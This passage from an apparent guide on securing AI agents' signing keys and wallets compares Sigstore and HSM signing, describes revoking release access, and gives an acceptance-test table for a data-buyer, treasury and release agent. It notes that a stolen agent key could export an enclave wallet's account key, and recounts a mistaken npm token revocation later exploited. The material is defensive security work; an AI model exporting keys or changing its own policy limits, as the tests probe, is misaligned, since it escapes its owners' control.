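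If the identity provider or Fulcio were hacked, an attacker could obtain certificates, but users' software should accept only certificates recorded in a public log, which the maintainers can check. An outage is less harmful but could delay an urgent security fix. The maintainers could keep a spare signing key in an HSM for such cases, though they would then have a permanent key to protect.

Any maintainer should be able to disable the release job, and two of them should have the right to revoke its npm publishing access. These steps prevent new releases but don't undo earlier ones, so the maintainers still have to warn users and publish a clean version.

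An HSM would be the better main signer for software on devices that can't check Sigstore's certificates and log, such as industrial controllers that check updates against one built-in public key. The second build and the two human approvals would still be needed. A company that doesn't want to depend on Sigstore's public service, or to publish the names of private projects in its log, can run its own copies of Fulcio and Rekor. It then needs an independent party to monitor the log, because an attacker who controls both the services and the only monitor could hide a false signature.

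### An acceptance test

Before relying on any of these designs, the owner should try to break it. A copy with a few dollars and lower limits is enough to test the wallets. The release agent can be tested on a package that nobody else installs.

| Test | Data buyer | Treasury agent | Release agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export the key using the agent's access | Works, so only the balance limits the loss | Fails | Finds no key, and can't read the signing job's identity token |
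| Exceed a limit | A payment above the balance fails | A sale above the daily cap fails, and so does a trade at a bad price | A version without both approvals gets no signature |
| Change the policy as the agent | Works for the $2 limit, so the owner shouldn't count on it | Raising the cap or adding a key fails | Editing the build instructions fails |
| Lose one component | The paper copy restores the wallet on another machine | Two directors can move the money without the enclave provider or the third director | The release stops when one build service is off, and the emergency procedure works |
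| Revoke the authority | The old key has nothing left to spend | The old session key fails | npm rejects a package from the disabled job |

The export test can reveal a serious weakness in an enclave wallet. In the design MetaMask published in October 2025, the agent's key can authorize an export of the account key if the enclave's policy allows it. That key can also authorize its own replacement. If the policy permits both, a thief with the agent's key can copy the account key and lock out the agent. The owner should try both requests and block the agent from making them.

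To test revocation, the owner should save a copy of the old credential and try to use it after revoking it. When Cline replaced its credentials on February 9, it deleted the wrong npm token. The page it used to check showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked, and someone used it eight days later to publish the unauthorized version.
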